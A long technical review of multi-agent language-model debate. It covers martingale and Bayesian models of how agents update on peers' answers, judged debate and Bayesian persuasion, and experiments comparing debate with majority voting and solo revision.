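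The order of the draws doesn't affect their probability. From the urn with three white balls and two black, the sequence white, white, black has probability 3/5 × 4/6 × 2/7, and the sequence black, white, white has the same probability, 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7. De Finetti's theorem then implies that the urn behaves exactly like repeated tosses of a single coin whose bias was drawn at the start from that beta distribution. The longer one watches the urn, the more precisely one can estimate the bias. In the same way, an agent in the model can become firmly settled in an opinion that came from the luck of its first few answers.

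Small changes to the urn's rule can remove the martingale property. Suppose someone draws three balls, returning each before drawing the next, and adds one ball of whichever colour came up at least twice. If white's share is 0.6, white comes up at least twice with probability 0.648, so its share tends to rise. If its share is below one half, it tends to fall. Pemantle shows that under this rule the urn ends up almost entirely one colour. Zero drift in a discussion therefore depends on agents being swayed in exact proportion to the number of answers they read.

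### Why a vote amplifies a small lead

The paper's first theorem is about the initial vote, which the agents cast before reading anything. Suppose all $N$ agents start with the same weights and the correct answer has the largest share. Let $\Delta$ be its lead, meaning its share minus that of the most popular wrong answer. If $N > K/\Delta^2$, then

$$P(\text{the vote is right}) \geq 1 - e^{-(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\; -\; 1)^2}.$$

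As $N$ grows, the right-hand side approaches 1, however small the lead. The proof compares each answer's share of the votes with its underlying probability. A wrong answer can tie with the correct one only if random variation in the votes closes a gap of at least $\Delta$. A standard inequality bounds the probability of so large a deviation, and this bound shrinks exponentially as the number of agents rises.

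The correct answer can win without a majority. If each agent gives it with probability 0.4 and each of two wrong answers with probability 0.3, a large enough group will almost certainly choose it by plurality. In this respect the theorem goes further than Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which covers two options and voters who are each right more than half the time.

The bound is loose for small groups. With two options and a belief of 0.6, the lead is 0.2 and the theorem applies only to groups of more than 50. For 200 agents it guarantees 63%, although the true probability is above 99%. Choi and colleagues also prove a version for agents who are right with probability $p_0 > 1/2$, which works for any number of them:

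$$P(\text{more than half are right}) \geq 1 - \exp\left(-2N\left(p_0 - \tfrac12\right)^2\right).$$

For 200 agents with a belief of 0.6, this gives 98%, but for five agents it gives only about 10%, while the true figure is 68%. For groups as small as those in most experiments, it is better to calculate the probability directly.

Voting works this well only if the correct answer is the most common one and the agents err independently. If a wrong answer is the most common, a bigger group will choose it more reliably. Once agents have read one another's answers, their errors are no longer independent.

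### Five agents and two options

A small example shows how the two theorems work together. Five agents choose between two options. Each agent starts with weights (3, 2) and reads all five answers.

Each agent has a belief of 0.6. The initial vote is right if at least three of the five answers are correct, which has probability

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.683.$$

Now the agents hold one round of discussion. If $c$ of the first answers were correct, every agent updates its weights to $(3 + c,\; 7 - c)$, so its belief becomes $(3+c)/10$. The agents draw new answers from these weights and vote again. The table lists the possible outcomes.

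| Correct first answers | Probability | Initial vote | Belief after the round | Chance that the new vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | wrong | 0.3 | 0.163 |
| 1 | 0.077 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.230 | wrong | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.346 | right | 0.6 | 0.683 |
| 4 | 0.259 | right | 0.7 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 0.078 | right | 0.8 | 0.942 |
| **Average** | | **right with probability 0.683** | **0.600** | **0.667** |

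The average belief is still 0.6, as the martingale theorem requires, but the vote after the discussion is right with probability 0.667, down from 0.683 for the initial vote. Accuracy falls because the discussion turns a right vote into a wrong one in 15.6% of cases and a wrong vote into a right one in only 14.1%.

The vote becomes less accurate because a rise in belief in the correct answer increases accuracy less than an equal fall reduces it. Raising belief from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the vote's accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces accuracy by about 18. The discussion spreads belief evenly around 0.6, so the losses outweigh the gains.

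The agents' shared evidence also explains the loss. Before the discussion, one agent's unlucky draw had no effect on the others, but afterwards a poor set of first answers influences all five. Each second answer is still right with probability 0.6, but any two of them now have a correlation of 0.05.

With only five voters the effect is small, but it grows with the size of the audience. Suppose 1,001 agents with weights (3, 2) all read the same five answers and then vote. Without reading anything, they would almost certainly have been right. After reading, their vote is almost certainly right if three or more of the five answers were correct, close to a coin toss if exactly two were, and almost certainly wrong if fewer were. The probability that they are right is therefore about 0.80. Adding voters can average out their separate errors, but not an error they all picked up from the same answers.

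A second round among the original five lowers the probability of a right vote slightly further, to 0.662. The changes then shrink, as in the urn. Over many rounds, the agents' shared belief settles at a value with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.17.

### What zero drift does and does not rule out

Under the theorem, discussion leaves the expected belief in the correct answer unchanged, but some later papers treat it as a proof that discussion leads groups astray. *Breaking the Martingale Curse* uses "Martingale Curse" for the failure of standard multi-agent debate to improve on majority voting, and attributes that failure to correlated errors that make agents converge on a wrong consensus. Groups of language models may well do this, but the theorem does not describe it, because a steady movement towards wrong answers would make belief in the correct answer a supermartingale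 that falls in expectation.

In the five-agent example, belief in the correct answer rises in 34% of discussions, falls in 32% and stays the same in 35% (rounded). Weighted by probability, the rises and the falls each total 0.041. Discussion leads some groups toward the wrong answer and others away from it, but these effects cancel over many discussions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) states the result accurately when it says that debate can be neutral in expectation under a symmetry condition.

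Experimental results fit the theorem if agents' individual accuracy stays level from round to round. A steady fall in accuracy is a sign that the agents are not updating as the model assumes, so it does not confirm the theorem.

Another misreading confuses an agent's belief with the accuracy of the group's vote. Zhu and colleagues describe the theorem correctly in their own analysis, writing that in expectation debate "neither helps nor hurts". But in their review of earlier work, they say Choi and colleagues proved that multi-agent debate cannot beat the accuracy of a majority vote in expectation. The martingale theorem does not imply that claim, which is false even within the model. If the five agents start with weights of (2, 3) instead of (3, 2), the wrong answer is ahead and the initial vote is right with probability 0.317. After one round of open discussion, average belief is still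 0.4, but the new vote is right with probability 0.333. The spreading-out of belief that hurt the vote when the correct answer was ahead helps it here, because it makes the outcome less certain and the group was probably wrong.

So discussion in this model can make the vote slightly better or slightly worse, depending on which answer is ahead at the start. Choi and colleagues conclude that essentially all of the benefit comes from majority voting, but they base this partly on their benchmark results, in which voting accounted for most of the gain over a single agent. The theorem alone shows only that an agent's expected accuracy does not rise when it counts the answers of others that are, on average, exactly as accurate as it is.

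### Partial networks and unlike agents

The condition can fail when agents read only some of the others' answers. Choi and colleagues therefore say that the martingale property is guaranteed for fully connected debate but not for sparse debate. Their simplest example has three agents in a line, each with weights (1, 1). The middle agent reads all three answers, and each of the other two reads its own and the middle agent's. If only the left agent answers correctly, the agents' beliefs in the correct answer become 0.5 on the left, 0.4 in the middle and 0.25 on the right.

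The agents' beliefs no longer match their neighbours' averages, so their next changes are partly predictable. By the drift formula, the left agent's belief should fall by about 0.017 and the middle agent's by about 0.006, while the right agent's should rise by about 0.025. These changes bring the beliefs closer together and add up to nearly zero.

Calculated from the start of the discussion, the expected gain is still zero. The total weight $S$ and the number of answers $n$ in the drift formula do not depend on what anyone answers. If all the agents begin with the same belief, each agent's expected belief in the next round is therefore an average of equal numbers, so it stays the same in that round and every later one. On the line it remains 0.5. This holds for any fixed network, so restricting who reads whom cannot by itself produce an expected improvement when everyone starts out equally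 accurate. Choi and colleagues conjecture that short debates on a ring, where each agent reads its two nearest neighbours, stay close to a martingale even for single agents.

Agents may also start with different beliefs, as they would if the group mixed strong and weak models. An individual agent's belief is then usually not a martingale, because the agent drifts towards the others. Choi and colleagues look instead at the *collective belief*, which is the share of the correct answer in everyone's weights combined:

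$$q_t = \frac{\sum_i S_{i,t}\, p_{i,t}}{\sum_i S_{i,t}},$$

where $S_{i,t}$ is the total weight of agent $i$. They show that $q_t$ is a martingale if all the agents have the same total weight and all read one another's answers. With equal totals, $q_t$ is simply the average of the agents' beliefs.

For example, suppose a strong agent has weights (8, 2) and a weak one has weights (3, 7), so their beliefs are 0.8 and 0.3. On average they produce 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 correct answers per round, and both add the same two answers to their weights. The strong agent's expected belief falls to 9.1/12, or 0.758, and the weak agent's rises to 4.1/12, or 0.342. The average stays at 0.55, although the pair would do better if the weak agent deferred to the strong one.

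The lack of an expected gain depends on the agents having equal total weights. If the strong agent's weights are multiplied by four, to (32, 8), its initial belief is the same but harder to move. Its expected belief then falls only to 0.788, while the weak agent's still rises to 0.342, so the average rises from 0.55 to 0.565. Discussion among unlike agents can therefore bring an expected gain if the more accurate ones are also harder to move. If the weak agent is harder to move instead, with weights of (12, 28) against the strong agent's original (8, 2), the average falls to 0.535.

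## Which assumptions the proof needs, and whether it reaches a judged debate

The proof of the martingale theorem never uses the fact that answer 1 is correct, so it also shows that an agent's expected belief in each wrong answer stays constant. Discussion can therefore favour the correct answer only if the way agents respond to one another depends on which answer is correct. The theorem's assumptions rule this out, and each is needed for a different step of the proof.

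### What each step of the proof uses

The proof starts from the update rule, in which every answer an agent reads adds 1 to a weight, whether the answer is right or wrong. Real agents also read the reasoning behind an answer, and a sound derivation may convince them more than a flawed one. Suppose each correct answer adds 1.5 and each wrong answer still adds 1. An agent with total weight $S$ and belief $p$ that reads $n$ answers, $c$ of them correct, then has a new belief of

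$$\frac{S\,p + 1.5\,c}{S + n + 0.5\,c}.$$

For the five agents with weights (3, 2), expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.647 in one round. If the wrong answers are more convincing and add 1.5 instead, it falls to 0.552. The expected number of correct answers is the same in both cases, but the proof's formula for the new belief no longer holds. Choi and colleagues suggest that the counts could also stand for weighted similarity scores between written answers, so that some responses have more influence than others. The theorem then holds only if the extra influence is unrelated to whether a response is correct.

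The next step replaces each neighbour's answer with its belief, which works only because agents in the model answer at random in proportion to their weights. If they always gave the answer they favoured, all five would answer correctly at the start, and one round would raise their belief in the correct answer to 0.8. Under the same rule, five agents with weights (2, 3) would all answer wrongly, and their belief in the correct answer would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

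The update rule also gives every peer the same influence, but this assumption matters only when some peers are more accurate than others. If all the peers have the same belief, an agent can count one peer's answer three times as heavily as another's and the drift is still zero. For the strong agent with weights (8, 2) and the weak one with weights (3, 7), the average belief stays at 0.55 when both answers count equally. It rises to 0.571 if the strong agent's answer adds 1.5 and the weak agent's adds 0.5, and falls to 0.529 if those amounts are swapped. Schemes that weight answers by the agents' confidence rely on this effect, so they help only if confident agents are right more often.

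The last step puts the agent's own belief in place of its neighbours' average, which is the theorem's stated condition. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* describes a system that generally breaks this condition. A leader answers alone and consults one peer at a time, but only if its own answer looks uncertain. Breaking the condition does not guarantee an improvement, because the leader drifts towards its peer's belief whether that is better or worse than its own. To prove a gain, *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* needs three more assumptions:

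- When the leader is uncertain, the peers it consults include one with correct reasoning at least a share $\rho$ of the time.
- Hearing that peer raises the leader's chance of being right by at least $\delta$.
- The leader loses nothing when no such peer turns up.

The gain is then at least $\rho\delta$ times the share of questions on which the leader is uncertain, which mostly restates the assumptions. If $\rho$ is 0.5, $\delta$ is 0.2 and the leader is uncertain on 30% of questions, the gain is at least three percentage points.

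The model also assumes that all the agents speak at once, but this turns out not to matter much. Choi and colleagues leave turn-taking to future work, but if identical agents hear every answer as it comes, the model becomes Pólya's original urn, with one draw at a time, and the drift is still zero.

### A proof that debate beats voting

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reached the opposite conclusion from a different model. Their agents do not count answers. Each one tries to infer a *latent concept*, meaning the right way to understand the question, from the question and from everyone's full responses. Write $\theta^*$ for the right concept, $\theta'$ for a wrong one, $x$ for the question and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for the responses. Bayes' rule then gives the odds in favour of the right concept:

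$$\frac{P(\theta^* \mid x, z)}{P(\theta' \mid x, z)} = \frac{P(\theta^*)}{P(\theta')} \times \frac{P(x \mid \theta^*)}{P(x \mid \theta')} \times \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{P(z_j \mid \theta^*)}{P(z_j \mid \theta')}.$$

Suppose an agent is undecided between two concepts and reads three responses. One contains a careful derivation that is nine times as likely under the right concept as under the wrong one. The other two are sketchy, and each is twice as likely under the wrong concept. The odds become 9 to 4 in favour of the right concept, a probability of 69%. An agent with weights (1, 1) that only counted the answers would end at 40%.

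Hu and colleagues assume that agents who have the right concept are more likely to answer correctly, that the question fits the right concept better than any wrong one, and that no agent rules the right concept out beforehand. They also assume that the responses are independent of one another once the concept is fixed, and that at least one opening response is a "seed", meaning that it fits the right concept best. From these assumptions they derive two theorems, that accuracy in the next round is higher when the current responses include a seed, and that the answer after the debate is right more often than the initial vote.

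Both proofs have gaps. The claim about seeds holds only if the other responses are comparable, because a set with one weak seed and four strong arguments for a wrong concept would mislead a reader more than five uninformative responses would. The proof about voting assumes that the initial vote is barely more accurate than the average agent, and that the difference becomes negligible in large groups. But for independent agents who are usually right, the difference grows with the size of the group. If each agent's belief in the correct answer is 0.6, the difference is 8 percentage points for five agents and nearly 40 for 1,001. The argument therefore supports at most a rise in the accuracy of individual agents, not the claim that debate beats a vote.

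The independence assumption is also doubtful after the first round. Five second-round responses may all repeat one first-round argument, and an agent that treats them as independent counts the same evidence five times. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that agents who copy one another would violate the assumption.

The experiments used seven agents and up to ten rounds. Debate scored higher than a majority vote in 15 of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark, the same in one and lower in six. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 77.8% to 81.8% when choosing which of two responses followed an instruction better. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% when judging whether statements about sport were plausible. Most of the reported standard errors are between two and four points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

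### A proof that similar agents follow the majority

A year earlier, Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, had used the same kind of model to reach a more pessimistic conclusion. If many responses make the same point, the formula multiplies by the same factor for each one. Suppose an agent favours the right concept at odds of 9 to 1, then reads ten similar responses, each 1.5 times as likely under a wrong concept as under the right one. The ten responses multiply the odds against the right concept by about 58, so the agent now favours the wrong one by more than 6 to 1. Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar responses grows, the agent's next response comes to depend only on the concept they share, and not on the other responses or even the question.

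They also prove that in a group of identical agents, the chance that the leading concept changes from one round to the next approaches zero as the group grows. Discussion among many copies of one model therefore tends to keep whichever concept led at the start.

The favourite may be a *shared misconception*. Estornell and Liu say an agent has a misconception if it rates some wrong concept as a better explanation than the right one for more than half of the questions of a certain kind. In their example, a question about the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads", the models all connected the song with West Virginia, then treated West Virginia and Virginia as the same place and answered wrongly. They prove that the more agents share a misconception, the lower the group's average accuracy at the end of the debate. This result compares groups with more and fewer mistaken agents, so it does not imply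 that accuracy falls from round to round.

In one experiment, a model saw eleven responses to a question, some of which came from models told to argue for a chosen answer. The chosen answer was always false in the arithmetic questions and in a test built around common falsehoods. The more of the eleven responses gave that answer, the more likely the model was to repeat it. The experiment did not vary the quality of the arguments, so it doesn't show how much reasons also sway the model.

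### Why these results do not conflict

Hu and colleagues assume that the question points towards the right concept. Estornell and Liu define a misconception as nearly the opposite case, where most questions of that kind seem to point towards a wrong concept. Their theorems about debate therefore apply to different kinds of question, and a group could improve on one kind and fail on the other.

The result about seeds is also compatible with zero drift. In the five-agent example, at least one opening answer is correct 99% of the time. Expected belief after a round is 0.603 in those cases and 0.3 in the rest, which averages to 0.6. Later accuracy is higher when a discussion contains a correct answer than when it has none, but discussion brings no gain on average. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* reconciles the two theories by separating a "neutral" regime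 from a "corrective" one, and gives the presence of a correct seed as the simplest sign of the corrective regime. But if any correct answer counted as a seed, almost every discussion in the model of Choi and colleagues would be corrective. The two models differ instead in whether a correct response looks different from a wrong one to the agent reading it.

In both Choi and colleagues' model and Estornell and Liu's, a large group of identical agents usually keeps the majority answer it started with. If 1,001 agents each have a belief of 0.6 in the correct answer, about 60% of them answer correctly. Agents who count those answers, as in Choi and colleagues' model, keep a belief close to 0.6. Agents who multiply the evidence, as in Estornell and Liu's model, become almost certain of whichever concept was ahead, which makes individual agents more accurate when that concept is right and less accurate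 when it is wrong.

### What a Bayesian judge can expect

In a judged debate, the belief to follow is the judge's. Suppose a judge gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the debate works like a signal that points to the correct answer 80% of the time. If the signal points to A, Bayes' rule raises the judge's belief in A to 0.8. If it points to B, belief in A drops to 0.2. Beforehand, the judge considers both outcomes equally likely, so the expected belief in A is

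$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5.$$

The judge's belief in A is a martingale under the judge's own probabilities. This holds for any Bayesian and any evidence, because a judge who expects to be more convinced of A after the debate should already be more convinced.

Yet the debate makes the judge much more accurate. Without it the judge is right half the time, and by following the signal the judge is right 80% of the time. Belief in the *correct* answer rises as well. If A is correct, the signal points to A with probability 0.8, so the judge's expected belief in A is

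$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

The figure for B is the same if B is correct. Someone who knows which answer is correct can predict the direction of the change, but the judge doesn't know and so can't predict it.

Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that this holds in general. Let $\pi$ be the judge's initial belief in the correct answer, $\rho_j$ the probability of signal $j$ given that this answer is correct, and $\lambda_j$ the probability the judge gives that signal beforehand. The expected belief in the correct answer after the signal is

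$$\pi \sum_j \frac{\rho_j^2}{\lambda_j} = \pi\left(1 + \sum_j \frac{(\rho_j - \lambda_j)^2}{\lambda_j}\right).$$

Squares cannot be negative, so this is never less than $\pi$. It equals $\pi$ only if every signal is as likely as the judge already expected. Over a series of signals, belief in the correct answer is a submartingale. Francetich and Kreps asked many colleagues in economics and statistics about this result, and none claimed to have known it. The statistician I. J. Good had published a stronger version in 1965 and credited it to Alan Turing.

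The guarantee concerns the average, so a Bayesian's belief may still move away from the truth most of the time. In one example, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded to show a five one time in five. If it is loaded, 80% of throws show another number and lower her estimate to 9.6%. The other 20% show a five and raise it to 11.8%, so her average estimate is just above 10%. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) extends the result from the average to the whole distribution of beliefs. For any level of belief in A, the judge is at least as likely to reach that level or higher if A is correct as the judge expected beforehand.

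The condition for equality also helps explain the martingale theorem. An agent with a belief of 0.6 in an answer expects 60% of the answers it reads to match that answer. If its neighbours' average belief is also 0.6, the share it reads will be 60% on average, so its belief will not rise or fall on average. Identical agents have the same weights, so one agent's answers contain no information that is missing from another's weights.

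### One advocate, or two

A rise in expected belief does not always make the verdict more accurate. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible from a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor may choose any investigation but must report the result honestly. The prosecutor's best choice clears four in seven of the innocent defendants and implicates everyone else. Exactly half of those implicated are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict.

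The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. Average belief in guilt is still 0.3, as Bayes' rule requires, and average belief in the truth rises from 0.58 to 0.70. But the verdict is right 70% of the time, no more often than acquitting everyone without any evidence would be. The prosecutor cannot make the judge less accurate, because a Bayesian who knows how the evidence was produced can do at least as well with it as without it. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot hide or distort a result, which is a strong assumption for an AI system arguing for a wrong answer. The example is closer to consultancy than to debate, because no opponent can order their own test.

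With two debaters, both may want the judge to have more information. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that, under certain conditions, one person expects a more informative experiment to bring another person's belief closer to her own. A debater who is sincerely certain of an answer should therefore welcome further evidence, whether or not the answer is correct, although a debater who is wrong will on average be disappointed.

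### Why the theorem does not carry over directly

The update rule in the martingale theorem makes little sense for a judge. In a debate with assigned sides, every round contains one answer for each side. A judge who began with weights (3, 2) and merely counted answers would move to (4, 3) and then (5, 4). The judge's belief in the first answer would fall from 0.6 to 0.571 and then 0.556, whichever answer was correct. Because the experimenter chose the sides, the answers themselves are not evidence, and the judge can learn only from the arguments, which the model of Choi and colleagues leaves out.

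The theorem applies when a discussion gives its listeners no new information, as when copies of one model exchange answers without reasons. A conclusion counts as new if the listener hasn't reached it, even if they could in principle have worked it out. For example, a judge may be unsure whether 8,051 is prime until a debater points out that it equals 83 × 97, which the judge can check with one multiplication. An ideal Bayesian would already have known this. The proofs about debaters and weak judges rely on judges being able to check far more than they can discover, so a judge can learn from a debate even when it starts with the same material as the debaters.

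The result of Francetich and Kreps requires the judge to know how likely each piece of evidence is under each answer, including how often a persuasive case is true. A debate can make a judge who is wrong about this less accurate. Suppose a judge working alone is right 70% of the time and believes that the more persuasive debater is right 80% of the time. Given that belief, the judge should always side with the more persuasive debater, even against a prior belief of 0.7. If that debater is right only 60% of the time, the debate lowers the judge's accuracy from 70% to 60%, while a judge who knew the true figure would have ignored the debate and stayed at 70%. If the more persuasive debater is right 90% of the time, the judge improves to 90% despite underestimating the debaters. For a judge whom rhetoric can sway, neither theorem determines whether debate raises or lowers accuracy, because that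 depends on how often the more persuasive side is also correct.

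## Experiments that follow group discussions round by round

The claim that discussion makes language models more accurate goes back to Du and colleagues. In their experiments on strings of arithmetic operations, groups were clearly more accurate after discussion than a vote on their initial answers. On some questions, every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still finished with the right one, which no vote on the first answers could have achieved. Discussion can therefore produce a correct answer as well as spread one. These cases don't show how often discussion turns right answers into wrong ones, and later studies count changes in both directions.

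### Seven benchmarks and two small models

Choi and colleagues compared voting and discussion on 1,698 questions from seven benchmarks. These cover arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and judging which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Five copies of a small open model answered each question and then debated for up to five rounds, with each copy reading the answers of all the others. The table gives the average score over the seven benchmarks.

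| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Initial vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For both models, the group's initial vote was the most accurate, and more discussion made its answer worse. After five rounds, the Qwen group was less accurate than one agent working alone.

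Nearly all of Qwen's loss came from two benchmarks, where the accuracy of its vote fell from 99% to 67% on arithmetic and from 94% to 83% on school mathematics. On the other five, accuracy averaged 69.1% for the initial vote and 68.6% after five rounds. Llama's loss was spread over six of the seven benchmarks. Stronger models lost much less. Three GPT-4 agents stayed within about 1.5 points of their initial vote on all four benchmarks that Choi and colleagues tested them on. The steep decline therefore seems to be a problem of small models, especially in mathematics, while the lack of a clear gain is more general.

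The scores also depend on how the software finds the final answer in an agent's text. When Choi and colleagues told agents to write the answer in a fixed format, Qwen scored 94% on school mathematics with the initial vote and 88.7% after two rounds of debate. With the extraction method of Du and colleagues, the vote scored 67% and debate 75.3%. An apparent gain of eight points can therefore arise because answers are easier for the software to extract after discussion. This may explain some of the gains in the original experiments, although those used a different model.

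### Flat averages and falling votes

The martingale theorem is about individual agents, so Choi and colleagues also tracked the average accuracy of the five agents before any vote. Most of the curves are nearly flat from round 1 to round 5. Qwen's agents stayed at 80% on medicine and rose from 82.3% to 83.4% on common sense. Formal logic is an exception, where accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5%.

The accuracy of a majority vote can fall even with zero drift, when each agent's expected accuracy stays the same. This happens because discussion makes the agents' errors correlated, as in the earlier five-agent example. Once all the agents agree, the vote is exactly as accurate as any one of them. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent scored 81%, so a complete loss of independence would have lowered the vote's accuracy from 99% to about 81%. It fell to 67%, which correlated errors alone can't explain.

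The curves begin after the first exchange, so they omit the drop in accuracy that occurred during it. Qwen's agents averaged 54% on arithmetic at round 1, far below the 81% that one agent scored alone. Across all seven benchmarks, Qwen's accuracy was 72% for a single agent, 67% after one round and 64% after five. Llama's accuracy fell less in the first round, from 62.0% to 60.7%. Qwen's results do not fit a pure martingale because accuracy drifted downward, mostly in the first exchange.

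Some of that drift may come from cut-off responses rather than persuasion. Choi and colleagues limited each response to 512 tokens (the word fragments models read and write), and an agent that reaches the limit before finishing leaves no readable answer.

They also ran a more direct test on formal logic, using a ring in which each agent reads only its neighbours' responses. They stopped the discussion at a given point, ran the next round five times from there, and compared accuracy before and after. In six such comparisons, the average change was between −0.5 and +2.3 points. This is close to zero drift and so consistent with a martingale, but it doesn't establish one, because the theorem requires zero drift on each question and these results are averages over questions. If discussion pushed agents towards whichever answer was ahead, accuracy would rise on easy questions and fall on hard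 ones, and the average could stay flat.

### Agents that reconsider alone

An agent can change its answer on a second attempt even if it hears from no other agent. Several studies from 2026 therefore add a control group of agents that revise alone. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, to five copies of GPT-4o. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, of which 1,040 had usable second answers. On each of these, every agent answered again three separate times from the same starting point: once seeing only its own earlier answer, once also seeing its peers' answers, and once seeing their reasoning as well.

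| | Answers changed | Agents' accuracy, disputed questions | Vote accuracy, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| With peers' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| With answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

The group vote was 1.1 points more accurate after discussion than before it, but it improved just as much when the agents reconsidered their answers alone, which used a third fewer tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, full debate made individual agents more accurate but didn't improve the vote, because it corrected 107 group answers and made 107 others wrong. The 95% interval for the difference in vote accuracy is about 0.6 points either way, so a large benefit is unlikely in this setting. The study covers only one round among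 copies of one model.

Hao and colleagues also separated beneficial from harmful revisions in 3,277 cases where an agent had kept its answer when reconsidering alone. In 960 of these cases, the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing only the peers' answers. The switch was beneficial in 349 cases and harmful in 295, and in 316 it replaced one wrong answer with another. In another 487 cases, the agent switched only when it could also read the peers' reasoning, and slightly more of these revisions were harmful (166) than beneficial (146).

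Many agents had no chance to improve. Among agents that were wrong and kept their answer when alone, 49% had no peer with the correct answer. To measure the effect of having one, Hao and colleagues took 250 agents that had begun with a wrong answer and varied how many of four peers gave the correct one:

| Peers with the correct answer | Agents that then answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
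| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

In the model behind the martingale theorem, every extra answer has the same influence. Here the first correct peer added only 8 points, while the second added 47. This looks more like the urn that gains a ball of the majority colour at each step and so drifts towards whichever colour is ahead.

Debate did worse in *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026). The study used teams of ten copies of a model with seven or eight billion parameters, and each copy answered once and then revised twice. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school math problems with awkwardly large numbers, and from five difficult subjects in the MMLU knowledge test. The study compared debate with isolated revision and with a control in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. On 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored highest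 with unrelated reasoning (63.2%), followed by isolated revision (61.0%) and debate (58.8%).

Debate scored below isolated revision in all six combinations of model and benchmark, while using two to three times as many tokens. The gaps for Llama could be due to chance, and five of the six combinations used only 100 problems. The largest gap was for Ministral 3 8B on GSM-Hard, where debate scored 20.7% and isolated revision scored 48.3%. That gap may partly reflect a 350-token limit on answers. On MMLU, the same limit had left 82% of Ministral's debate answers unreadable, because reading its peers' responses made its own longer. Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the limit for MMLU only.

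Their revision rates look more favourable to debate at first. On the MMLU questions, Qwen's agents corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers in the final round and abandoned 12.9% of their correct ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the team's poor score partly to voting, since individual exchanges seemed to help on balance. But the two percentages refer to groups of different sizes. If $a$ is the share of agents that are right, $b$ the rate of beneficial revision and $h$ the rate of harmful revision, the drift is

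$$(1-a)\,b - a\,h.$$

With 60% of agents right, the gain is 0.40 × 18.9, or 7.6 points, and the loss is 0.60 × 12.9, or 7.7 points, so the drift is almost zero. In general, the drift is zero when accuracy $a = b/(b+h)$, which is 59.4% here. The agents' accuracy at the end of the debate was 59.9%. When most agents are right, more of them can switch to a wrong answer than to the right one, so the group's accuracy can fall even if each wrong agent is more likely to switch than each right one.

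### How many independent voters remain

Besides changing accuracy, discussion can make agreement less informative. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran groups of three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 4 E4B on 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety, 1,700 of which had a reference answer. The main debates lasted three rounds, and debates on 600 of the questions lasted twelve. Control agents reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds.

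One way to describe lost independence is the number of *effective voters*, meaning how many independent voters would give as much information as the group. A common formula for $N$ voters whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

Three agents count as three effective voters if they are independent, but as only one if they are always right or wrong together. In the earlier five-agent example, one round of discussion produced a correlation of 0.05, which leaves about 4.2 effective voters, and unlimited rounds would leave about 3.4. Batra and colleagues found a far larger loss in real models. Their three debaters approached roughly one effective voter over the long debates, while agents that reconsidered alone kept substantially more independence.

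On questions with fixed options and readable answers, debate still beat the initial vote by about one percentage point for two of the models. The third model's gain was smaller and could be chance. But debate produced more unanimous wrong answers than isolated reconsideration did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. A user who treats three matching answers as strong confirmation would therefore be misled more often after a debate, even if the debate slightly improved average accuracy.

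Agents from different companies can also converge quickly. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) tested seven models from seven providers on whether computer programs were correct. Shu calls the models judges, though they had no debate to judge. They first gave verdicts on 600 programs without seeing one another's answers, then read one another's verdicts and short extracts of reasoning over three rounds. On the 291 programs with readable verdicts in every round, they were unanimous on 39.5% at first, 95.2% after one round and 99.3% by the third. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in the first round, and 96.3% of changed verdicts followed the majority that the judge had seen.

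Shu's controls suggest that most of the rise in unanimity came from asking the judges again, and that peer pressure played a smaller part. A second look without any information about their peers produced 79.6% of the rise. Showing judges their peers' real verdicts without the reasoning brought this to 91.5%, so seeing verdicts accounted for most of the remainder. The full exchange then added 4.3 percentage points of unanimity. Judges also moved towards random verdicts when shown them.

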